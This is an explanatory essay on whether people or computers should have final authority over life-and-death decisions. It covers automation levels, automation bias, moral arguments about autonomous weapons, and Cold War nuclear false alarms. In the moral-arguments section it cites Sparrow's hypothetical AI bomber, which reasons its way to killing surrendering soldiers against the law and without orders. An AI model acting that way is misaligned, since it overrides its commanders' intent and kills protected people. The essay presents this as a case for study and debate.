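# Who should have the last word when lives are at stake: the case against delegating to computers, and the evidence on automation surprise

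## What it means to give a computer the decision

Automation means having a machine do a job that a person used to do. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it similarly and doesn't require the machine to be clever. In the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gives an example from 1849, when Austrian forces attacked Venice with unmanned balloons that carried explosives.

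Software is now involved in many more dangerous decisions than it used to be. Computers fly airliners for most of a journey, steer cars on motorways, and propose or select military targets. Many philosophers, engineers and campaigners hold that wherever such a decision can kill, a person should keep *final authority*, meaning that the person's decision takes effect when the person and the computer disagree. Others reply that people make mistakes too, and that final authority should go to whichever of the two makes fewer.

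Much of the case for human authority assumes that the person who holds it will notice when the computer is wrong and act in time. Final authority saves a life only if both happen. Researchers have studied how often they do, and under what conditions, since the 1980s, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with a monitoring job that people are badly suited to.

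### Four jobs inside one decision

People who say that a computer "decides" combine several jobs under one word. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. When a car is closing on a stopped lorry, a sensor measures the gap, software works out that the two will collide, the driver or the computer chooses to brake rather than swerve, and one of them applies the brakes. A designer can automate any of these jobs and leave the rest to the driver. A collision warning does the first two, while automatic emergency braking does all four. Software that recommends an action for a person to accept or reject, such as a program that proposes a drug dose or a target, is called a *decision-support system*.

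A person can have final authority over an action while a computer supplies the grounds for it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) describes a flight simulation in which twelve professional pilots had to track, monitor and hit targets. In the fully automated condition, the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon without any input from the pilot. In the partly automated condition, the computer did the locating and identifying, but the pilot kept final control over the release. Pilots made the largest tracking errors when they did all the targeting by hand, so automation freed some capacity for the rest of the job. But if the computer in the partly automated condition misidentifies a target, a pilot who relies on its identification will be wrong too.

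In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators had full authority to choose an action, but their choice did harm because the information that reached them was wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that after automatic controls had started the auxiliary pumps, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument measured the cooling water directly, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing, overrode the safety system and shut off the remaining pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

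Parasuraman and colleagues also graded automation on a ten-step scale. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the person. The middle steps matter most for final authority. At the fifth, the computer acts if the person approves; at the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts; at the seventh, it acts and then informs the person. Some specialists doubt that such scales predict much. In an exchange with another researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. That is a fair criticism of the scale as a theory, but its terms are still useful for describing how much authority a computer has.

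### In, on and out of the loop

Those middle steps correspond roughly to three phrases common in the debate on weapons and now used well beyond it. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. A person *on the loop* can only veto, because the system acts unless stopped. A person *out of the loop* has no part in the action. DiNapoli (2026) grants in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the Pentagon's use of AI, that the phrases are appealing because they are simple. They are also vague, as three examples show.

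Pilots can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another during the same approach to landing. On many approaches, an autopilot follows a radio beam down towards the runway. The pilots are on the loop for the steering, because the autopilot makes continual small corrections without their approval and they step in only if something looks wrong. They are in the loop for the decision to land, because at a set height they must see enough of the runway to continue, and otherwise they climb away.

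When a car holds its lane and speed while the driver watches, the driver is on the loop the whole time. The car acts without the driver's prior approval, but the driver can override it by steering or braking. The value of that veto depends on whether the driver is paying attention.

An air-defence battery in automatic mode detects an incoming missile, classifies it and fires an interceptor unless the operator stops it, perhaps with only seconds to do so. In the 2012 edition of its directive on such weapons, the US Department of Defense allowed human-supervised systems to be used for local defence against attacks that came too fast or in too great a number. The systems could protect only manned bases and manned platforms such as ships, and could not target people. Automation lets these systems respond faster, but it also leaves the operator less time to veto a shot.

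A human veto can be so limited that it hardly counts. Human Rights Watch took this view in 2012, when it applied the term "fully autonomous weapon" both to weapons with no human involvement and to weapons whose human oversight was too limited to matter. The Pentagon defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The 2023 definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) expressly includes systems that an operator can override. The Pentagon therefore counts a supervised air-defence battery as an autonomous weapon however good the supervision is, while for Human Rights Watch it depends on the supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* concludes that the term has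 no settled meaning, which seems right.

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does, as Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in the words of a 2023 Department of Defense release. Many campaigners instead want *meaningful human control*, a standard that governments still dispute in talks on a weapons treaty. Roughly, it means that a person must understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force, not merely press a button.

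### The line between driving and being driven

For cars, the engineering body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, with at most warnings and momentary help from the car. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions but may require the driver to take over. At level 4 it does not need the driver to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 it is not limited to certain conditions.

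The step that matters is from level 2 to level 3 of driving automation. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, describes "a very bright line" between the two and rejects the marketing term "Level 2-Plus". Her example is General Motors' Super Cruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but is still level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong. The driver has to catch the failures that come without a warning, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

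At level 3 the driver may stop watching but must resume control when the car hands it back, a narrower duty called the *takeover*. SAE International's *J3016* (2018), an earlier edition of the standard, compares noticing the car's request to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored the alarm. The car must keep driving for "at least several seconds" after its request. Wendling adds that it makes no sense to hand over in the middle of an emergency, so a level 3 car has to manage the time-critical moments itself. At level 4 the car must also bring itself to a safe state, for example by stopping on the shoulder. The 2018 edition lets designers give the computer final authority during that manoeuvre by denying the occupant control, to reduce the risk of a crash.

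The scheme's levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) spells out that a driver who ignores the road with cruise control engaged is still the driver. The labels "level 2" and "human in the loop" therefore describe what people ought to be doing, not whether they do it. This distinction matters on the roads now, because NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells buyers that every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times.

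### Ways for supervision to fail

An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. For example, a pilot might expect the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet, then see it climb through 10,500. A frequent cause is *mode error*, in which the operator takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. For instance, a driver might let go of the wheel, thinking lane-steering is on when only the cruise control is.

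*Automation bias* is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It can cause errors of commission, as when a doctor drops a correct diagnosis because a program suggests a wrong one, or of omission, as when a pilot misses a failing engine because no warning light came on. *Complacency* is checking an automated system too seldom because it has usually worked, as when an air traffic controller stops scanning for converging aircraft after months in which the conflict detector found every pair. The two overlap, and some psychologists would merge them. A missed engine failure could be either, depending on whether the pilot took the unlit warning light as evidence that the engine was working or had stopped checking.

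People can also trust automation too little. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. For example, a doctor who sees a dosing program make one bad mistake may overrule it from then on, with worse results for her patients. Designers want *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. This is hard to achieve because an operator may see thousands of correct outputs for every wrong one.

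Fear of blame can distort the judgement further. "It is a huge risk to override a machine and then be wrong", Ito said in the National Academies talk. But operators who leave the machine alone can still be blamed. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for an accident after having had little control over the system. Philosophers also worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

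### What a supervisor has to achieve

Suppose a computer makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A supervisor who catches half of the errors prevents 50. If she also overrules one in every thousand of the correct decisions, she adds about 100 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to about 150. In general, if the computer is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the supervisor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its correct decisions, she reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. If *c* and *w* stay the same, this condition becomes harder to meet as the computer improves, because there are fewer errors for her to correct and more correct decisions for her to overrule.

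These numbers are invented, and the sum treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true. An operator who wrongly vetoes an air-defence shot may let a missile through, while one who wrongly allows it may kill the passengers of an airliner. There may also be moral reasons to keep a person in charge that are unrelated to the number of errors. But anyone who defends human authority on grounds of safety needs some estimate of *c* and *w*, and some of the available kinds of evidence are better than others for estimating them.

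Argument can show what follows from a principle, such as whether a killing could be wrong even if the machine that chose it errs less than soldiers do, and it can expose a hidden assumption, but it can't measure either quantity. Experiments come closest to measuring both, because the researcher plants the failure, knows when it happened and can count how many people noticed. They are less realistic than real work, however, because failures come more often in a simulator session than in a working year and nobody dies as a result.

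Surveys and voluntary incident reports capture surprises that ended harmlessly, but they depend on memory and on who chooses to answer, and pilots cannot report errors they never noticed. Accident investigators can reconstruct events almost second by second, but they start from cases in which the defences failed, so they cannot tell how many crews met the same fault and dealt with it. How to divide the blame is also often open to argument. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident except for human failures, but it also called, Elish notes, for much more attention to the design of the controls that had misled the operators.

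Operating records, such as crashes per million miles or the number of times an automatic system stepped in, include the uneventful cases that accident files leave out, so researchers can use them to calculate rates. But it is hard to compare those rates fairly with human performance. A driverless car that works only in good weather on well-mapped streets has an easier job than the average driver, and no record shows which crashes a person in charge would have had or avoided on the same trips.

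## Moral arguments for leaving the decision to kill with a person

Many opponents of autonomous weapons have looked for reasons to leave the decision to kill with a person that would hold even if a computer killed the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Four arguments recur in their work: someone must be able to answer for a wrongful death; nobody should die by the decision of a thing that cannot understand what a life is; the law of war calls for judgement that software lacks; and a soldier, unlike a machine, can refuse to fire. Most of this writing is about weapons rather than cars or aircraft, because only weapons are designed to kill.

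### Deaths that nobody can answer for

When a machine does harm, people usually blame the operator if it worked as the manual describes and the manufacturer if it did not. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this does not work for machines that learn. His premise is that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. He imagined a robot pet that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it. The manufacturer also cannot remove all such errors in advance, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some.

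Matthias did not expect society to give these machines up. For war, the philosopher Robert Sparrow drew a harsher conclusion. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. It knows that they want to surrender and has some reason for killing them anyway, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

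1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for them, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. The commander cannot, because her orders influence the machine's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine cannot, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a thing that does not suffer.
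5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He writes that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control them but don't understand enough to bear the blame.

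The third premise looks the weakest. Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders do control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible simply because they are in command. After all, an officer does not determine what her troops do either. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the whole argument is incoherent because it requires a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. But child soldiers seem to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them, so Himmelreich's reply is more promising.

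Holding the commander responsible works well for weapons with predictable faults. A commander who sends a weapon with a known error rate into a crowded street has made a choice that she can answer for, and Sparrow grants that existing weapons are like long-range artillery in this respect. It is harder to justify for the bomber he imagines, which kills prisoners. The officer who launched it may have been reckless, but she did not order the killings, and it would be unjust to punish her as if she had.

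Legal responsibility for a killing by an autonomous weapon is also hard to assign. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN Human Rights Council, points out that commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. It is unclear whether commanders could understand a weapon's software well enough to be held liable in this way. He suggests that states could assign responsibility before each use of the weapon and record every lethal attack.

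Fewer mistakes by the machine would not refute Sparrow, since the bomber in his example doesn't make one. But if the machine killed fewer civilians overall, refusing to use it because of his first premise would mean accepting extra deaths so that somebody could answer for each of them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argued that the crucial question is whether the technology distributes the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible, and that some killer robots would distribute them fairly. On this view, a government that regulates the design properly could defend using them even if nobody was to blame for an occasional death. That seems right where the choice is between more deaths and fewer.

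### Killing without regard for the person killed

A killing by a machine may wrong the victim even when someone is clearly to blame for it. Heyns argues that a killing, including that of an enemy fighter in wartime, is acceptable only if a human being has deliberated about it and accepted moral responsibility for it. A machine can do neither, because it has no morality and cannot die. He concludes that machines should not have the power of life and death over people, however well they perform and even if they save lives on average.

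Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, reached a similar conclusion through a legal argument. He holds that a killing is arbitrary, and so violates the right to life, unless a person has considered that particular use of force. An officer may pass this duty to another responsible person, whom she must then oversee, but not to a machine, because a machine is not a responsible person. Comparing this with a court, he argues that a program should not replace a judge even if it reached better verdicts, because defendants have a right to question how a rule applies to them and to have a human being weigh the answer.

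Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American lawyers who oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, objected that the idea that a person must make the decision to kill is a moral principle one either accepts or does not. Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, which addresses human beings throughout. But the treaties may address human beings only because nobody else could fight when governments wrote them.

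Older weapons raise a further difficulty for the dignity argument. A gunner who fires over a hill never sees whom the shell kills, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Sharkey (2018) concluded that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways but are not unique in this, so their opponents should not rely on dignity alone. The argument's defenders accept the comparison with mines. Heyns counts the lack of a human decision among the reasons for the ban on landmines, and Sparrow condemns mines because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

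Artillery is a harder case for those who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity. They can say that the gunner chose a place and a moment, but so does a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one valley for one hour. Dignity therefore seems to be a reason for limiting each human decision to a small area and a short period, more than a reason for treating robots differently from every other weapon. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) came to think that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics had acknowledged.

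The dignity argument would hold even if machines made no errors. But suppose villagers could choose between a robot that kills one civilian in every hundred attacks and soldiers who kill five. Many would choose the robot, and the families of the soldiers' four additional victims would take little comfort in knowing that a person had thought about the decision. Heyns has a better answer, based on long-term effects. The leaders who had taken the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and he fears that societies that no longer feel the burden of killing will do more of it. However, this is a prediction about the number of wars rather than a claim about what each victim deserves.

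### Surrender, wounds and proportionality

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a broader case against delegation in a 1976 book. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement and also draws on emotion. *Judging Computation* quotes his view that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but "ought not be given such tasks". He thought that even their correct answers would rest on grounds that no human being should accept.

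The law of war contains many decisions of the kind Weizenbaum had in mind. Soldiers may not attack people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. They may attack a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities, but Asaro shows how much that phrase covers. He cites guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, which has three tests:

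- The civilian's act must be likely to cause military harm, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
- It must cause the harm directly, in one step.
- Its aim must be to support one side to the detriment of the other.

A woman who shoots at soldiers to stop them from murdering her family would fail the third test, so she keeps her protection as a civilian, even though she may look just like a fighter on camera. Proportionality is even harder to judge. Before an attack, someone must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the expected military advantage. Heyns notes that lawyers explain this rule with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith".

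Opponents reason from such cases that machines cannot lawfully choose whom to attack, because the law requires an attacker to understand intentions and context, and machines do not. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) made this case with the example of a soldier who must tell a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant. ICRC (2021) adds that the effects of autonomous weapons are difficult to anticipate and limit. A commander can hardly weigh the harm of an attack in advance if she doesn't know what the weapon will hit.

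The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines might obey the law of war better than people do. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would translate the law and a mission's orders into constraints and block any action that violated them. According to Asaro, Arkin also argued that a machine could sacrifice itself where nobody would expect a soldier to, so it would not need to shoot first out of fear. Heyns concedes much of this. A soldier who meets an unknown figure may fire at once to save his own life, while a robot can move closer and shoot only if the other person does. Heyns guesses that machines could meet the legal standard in some settings, such as returning fire on a traditional battlefield, but might fail in others, such as when a civilian is carrying a large piece of metal.

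Arkin's governor can block an attack on surrendering soldiers only if other software has recognised that they are surrendering. It applies the rules to facts it is given, but in Asaro's examples most of the difficulty lies in getting the facts right. Whether machines can do that depends on the technology, so answers soon go out of date. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known system could draw insight from contradictory legal perspectives. Language models now do this passably in writing, although spotting a surrender through a drone's camera is a different task. If a machine judged better than soldiers, the claim that machines cannot judge would be false.

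Weizenbaum's claim that computers *ought not* to judge could still stand if machines judged more accurately than people. ICRC (2018) takes a similar position, putting human agency first among the ethical considerations that apply to both simple and sophisticated weapons. But the claim would then need some other support, most likely the dignity argument, which has the same difficulties.

If a machine becomes better than people at telling civilians from combatants, Asaro proposes that it give advice and leave the decision to the soldier. Soldiers would then improve on the machine only if they caught bad advice more often than they overruled good advice. So this moral proposal depends on how people use automated advice, which psychologists can measure.

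### Mercy and refusal

Soldiers sometimes spare people out of decency when the law allows them to kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. According to the argument from mercy, a machine that follows its program would not hold back in this way, so replacing soldiers with machines would remove a protection that no treaty provides. Human Rights Watch lists such non-legal protections separately from its legal case. Refusing orders may matter most when a government turns its weapons on its own people, and Heyns repeats an observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

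Emotion also leads soldiers to kill people they should have spared. Fear and revenge have caused massacres, and Arkin's machine would feel neither. Its governor could also block an unlawful order, but this helps only if the people who give the orders do not control the governor. A regime that meant to fire on a crowd could buy weapons without one, but it would have more trouble finding conscripts willing to shoot.

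Part of the argument holds even if machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The enemy Orwell spared was a lawful target, so shooting him would not have counted as a mistake. A machine that never broke the law but took every lawful shot could kill more people than soldiers who sometimes broke it. Heyns has this in mind when he warns against replacing soldiers with machines that always meet the minimum standard but can never exceed it. It is hard to say whether mercy saves more lives than rage takes, partly because decisions not to fire seldom leave a record.

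### Authority without control

Asaro calls human involvement in the decision to kill necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs training, good information and enough time to deliberate, and must be accountable for the result. He writes that someone who approves a stream of targets from a screen under time pressure may be "no better than an automaton". Similarly, Heyns regards a supervisor on the loop as out of the loop in practice if the machine decides in a tiny fraction of a second, using information that the supervisor cannot inspect. Sparrow saw that his own problem returns when a pilot fires at an icon that software has labelled as hostile. The pilot has the last word, but it is unclear whether he should be held responsible if the label is false.

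In practice, the blame often goes to the operator anyway. Elish calls this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system and the organisation behind it. The operator's last action, such as shutting off the pumps at Three Mile Island, is easy to find, whereas the design choices that made it likely are spread over many people and years.

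Nominal authority therefore does not settle who is responsible. In an example from Matthias, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had the controls, but nobody would think the loss was her fault. Sparrow warned that armies could close the responsibility gap only by punishing officers for things outside their control. An officer punished in this way would be a crumple zone.

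Some operators are careless, and these arguments don't excuse them. A designer could also abuse Elish's idea as easily as an operator could, by pointing to a warning light that somebody ignored. A fair test is whether a competent, attentive person with the same displays and the same amount of time would have noticed the fault and stopped it. If most would not, Asaro is persuasive in arguing that it is irresponsible to design or use a system that puts people in that position.

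### Reasons and understanding

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what control requires when a person does not operate the system directly. They drew on the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of control Matthias had also used, and proposed two conditions.

The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander wants an air-defence battery to spare airliners, the battery must behave differently when the approaching aircraft is an airliner. An operator's ability to press a stop button is not enough.

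The second is *tracing*. It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one of the people who designed or used it. That person must understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

An operator who approves targets every few seconds without knowing how the software chose them is in the loop but can still fail both conditions. A system that runs with nobody watching can meet both if its behaviour reliably follows its designers' reasons and someone who understands it has accepted responsibility. This account improves on the vocabulary of loops because it explains why adding a person sometimes adds no control. It answers Sparrow's objection better than Heyns's or Asaro's. A system could satisfy both conditions and still kill someone whose death no person had considered, and Asaro wants a human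 decision in each use of force.

Both conditions are hard to apply. The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons count when a commander, her government and the civilians below want different things. It is also hard to guarantee for machines that keep learning, since a weapon that tracked its commander's reasons in testing may stop doing so in use. The tracing condition depends on what a person understands, which an army can certify more easily than it can ensure. An operator may have passed the course and signed the form, and still misread what the system is doing.

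## Engineering arguments that software should not have the last word

Engineers have a separate case against giving computers final authority, based on how software fails. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, made this case in 1985 when he resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel. The panel was studying computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. The software would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign targets to weapons, with little chance for a person to intervene. Parnas resigned because he thought nobody could build such software and have good reason to trust it, not because he objected to weapons research.

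### Software that must work the first time

In older branches of engineering, small changes usually have small effects. If a beam holds under one tonne and under two, it will hold under one and a half. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, pointed out that programs behave differently because they have an enormous number of distinct states, and one changed digit can send a program down a path that no test has covered. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, releasing a program once they are finding new errors slowly enough and repairing it in use. Parnas mentions programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

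The builders of a missile defence system could not test it realistically without a nuclear war. They would not know how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. The battle would be over before anyone could repair a fault. Parnas added that the known methods for keeping a damaged system running work only if its parts fail rarely and independently, which they would not do under attack.

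This is more an argument against relying on the system at all than for putting a person in charge of it, since an officer with a veto could have done little in such a short battle. It also doesn't apply to most automation. Makers of aircraft and cars, for example, can test their software in real conditions for years and fix it between trips.

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, examined the computers already used to warn the United States and the Soviet Union of missile attacks. Some strategists favoured *launch-on-warning*, which means firing back based on sensor data before any enemy warhead has landed. Borning argued that the computers' reliability was too doubtful to risk a nuclear war on, and that human judgement had been essential in catching their errors so far. He did not claim to prove that they would fail.

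### Where the failures come from

On 5 October 1960, the warning system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon. The designers had forgotten to allow for the moon, so the calculation left out the true explanation and the 99.9 per cent figure was worthless. Borning argues more generally that designers test for the circumstances they expect, so their tests miss unexpected ones. A program also typically gives no sign that it has gone beyond its limits.

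The moon alarm was also an error in the specification, the description of what a program should do. If the specification is wrong, flawless code will reproduce the mistake. The Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles off target because a programmer had ignored the Earth's motion around the Sun, and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft later crashed with flight-control software that worked as specified. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification meets people's needs, so proving the 1960 software correct would not have prevented the moon alarm.

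Designers guard against breakdowns by adding spares. If three computers each fail independently on one mission in 1,000, all three will fail on one mission in a billion. But spares don't protect against a fault in a program they all share, because the computers may all fail on the same mission. Borning gives the example of the space shuttle, which had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A repair to an earlier timing bug had created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step, and this delayed the first launch. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, a single fire in a cable tray disabled many safety systems that were meant to back each other up.

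The same problem affects fleets. A thousand cars with the same software may all misjudge the same corner, whereas human drivers misjudge different corners on different days, but one repair can fix all the cars.

Speed makes each of these faults harder to catch. Borning warned that as data increased and deadlines tightened, people would have less time to check the computers' output. He criticized a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin to launch about 50 missiles, perhaps unarmed, if satellites detected a massive attack. A coded signal would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that random noise had almost no chance of reproducing the code. Borning accepted the calculation but called it misleading because it covered only one possible failure. The launch would depend on a single kind of sensor, and Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming might fire back before learning that they were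 unarmed.

### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the data matched the pattern of an all-out attack and appeared at four command centres at once. Neither the pattern nor a comparison between the centres gave any reason for doubt. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

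Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure after months of tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although the press had heard that someone loaded the wrong tape.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognize as false. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles from submarines and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a Department of Defense memo, *False Missile Alert* (1980), that the Pentagon's display later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip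 was replacing some of the zeros with twos.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators, list three reasons why the officers disbelieved the displays:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The sequence of launches made no sense as an attack.
- The command centres were seeing different numbers.

All the centres reached this conclusion within minutes. Three days later the fault recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

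Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty near Moscow on 26 September 1983, had less evidence. His computer reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says he doubted the warning mainly because he thought the Americans would open a war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. But missiles from the United States took about half an hour to arrive, and by Borning's figures radar could confirm them only about halfway through the flight. Petrov therefore had to doubt the warning before the best evidence was available. He reported a false alarm to his superiors.

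### How much the alarms prove

The officers were right every time, but since every alarm was false, an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have had the same record. The alarms suggest that officers catch most of the computer's errors, but they can't show how often officers would overrule a correct warning, because no real attack ever came. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that began amid stray data.

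Even the share of errors that officers catch is uncertain. If an officer had believed a false alarm and started a nuclear war, probably no historians would be left to count it. The surviving records are also poor. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences to assess possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or about two a week. Yet before June 1980 NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers, and its spokesmen could say only that there might be two or three a year. Borning could not establish whether the Soviet system had failed in similar ways. GAO (1985), the US Congress's auditor, testified that false warnings were still occurring.

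Accounts of the known alarms conflict too. Borning writes that the alert of 3 June was cancelled after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, while according to Brown's memo the officers' conference ended after 32 minutes. In a much-repeated story, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone at three in the morning that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in another call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

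The quality of the human judgement is also hard to assess. The senators thought the United States had been nowhere near war in June 1980, but they found "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognised the error. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. A State Department official (1979) complained of complacency about false alerts.

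In October 1979 a radar reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. In the White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) says the duty officer should technically have brought in the defence secretary but did not. The object was an old rocket falling out of orbit, so the delay did no harm, but it would have looked like negligence if the object had been a missile.

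The officers in 1979 and 1980 also had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to consult it. A program that required satellite and radar data to agree would have rejected the same alarms. SAC later similarly required its own staff, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Petrov's reasoning is better evidence for human judgement because it drew on an idea of why anyone would start a nuclear war, which a warning program did not have. But it would have misled him if the Americans had planned to begin with a small strike. He also had no power to launch anything, so we can only guess whether a different report from him would have led to war.

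All these alarms came in peacetime. Borning expected officers to be slower to blame the computer during a crisis, which is when a mistake would be most dangerous. I find this the most worrying of his points, but the records contain no case that tests it.

### Fallible people and better software

People also fail in situations that nobody foresaw. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. Borning recounts that one general feared the combination might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack. People had misread the evidence. The jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on exercise. Written procedures don't remove the problem,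 because an officer who follows a checklist is limited by what its writers foresaw, just as a program is limited by what its designers foresaw.

Software engineering has also improved since the 1980s. The proofs of correctness that Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), JMC, apparently the AI pioneer John McCarthy, replied that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof for the core of an operating system, which had nearly 9,000 lines. Such proofs weaken the argument from coding errors, but they do not rule out errors in the specification.

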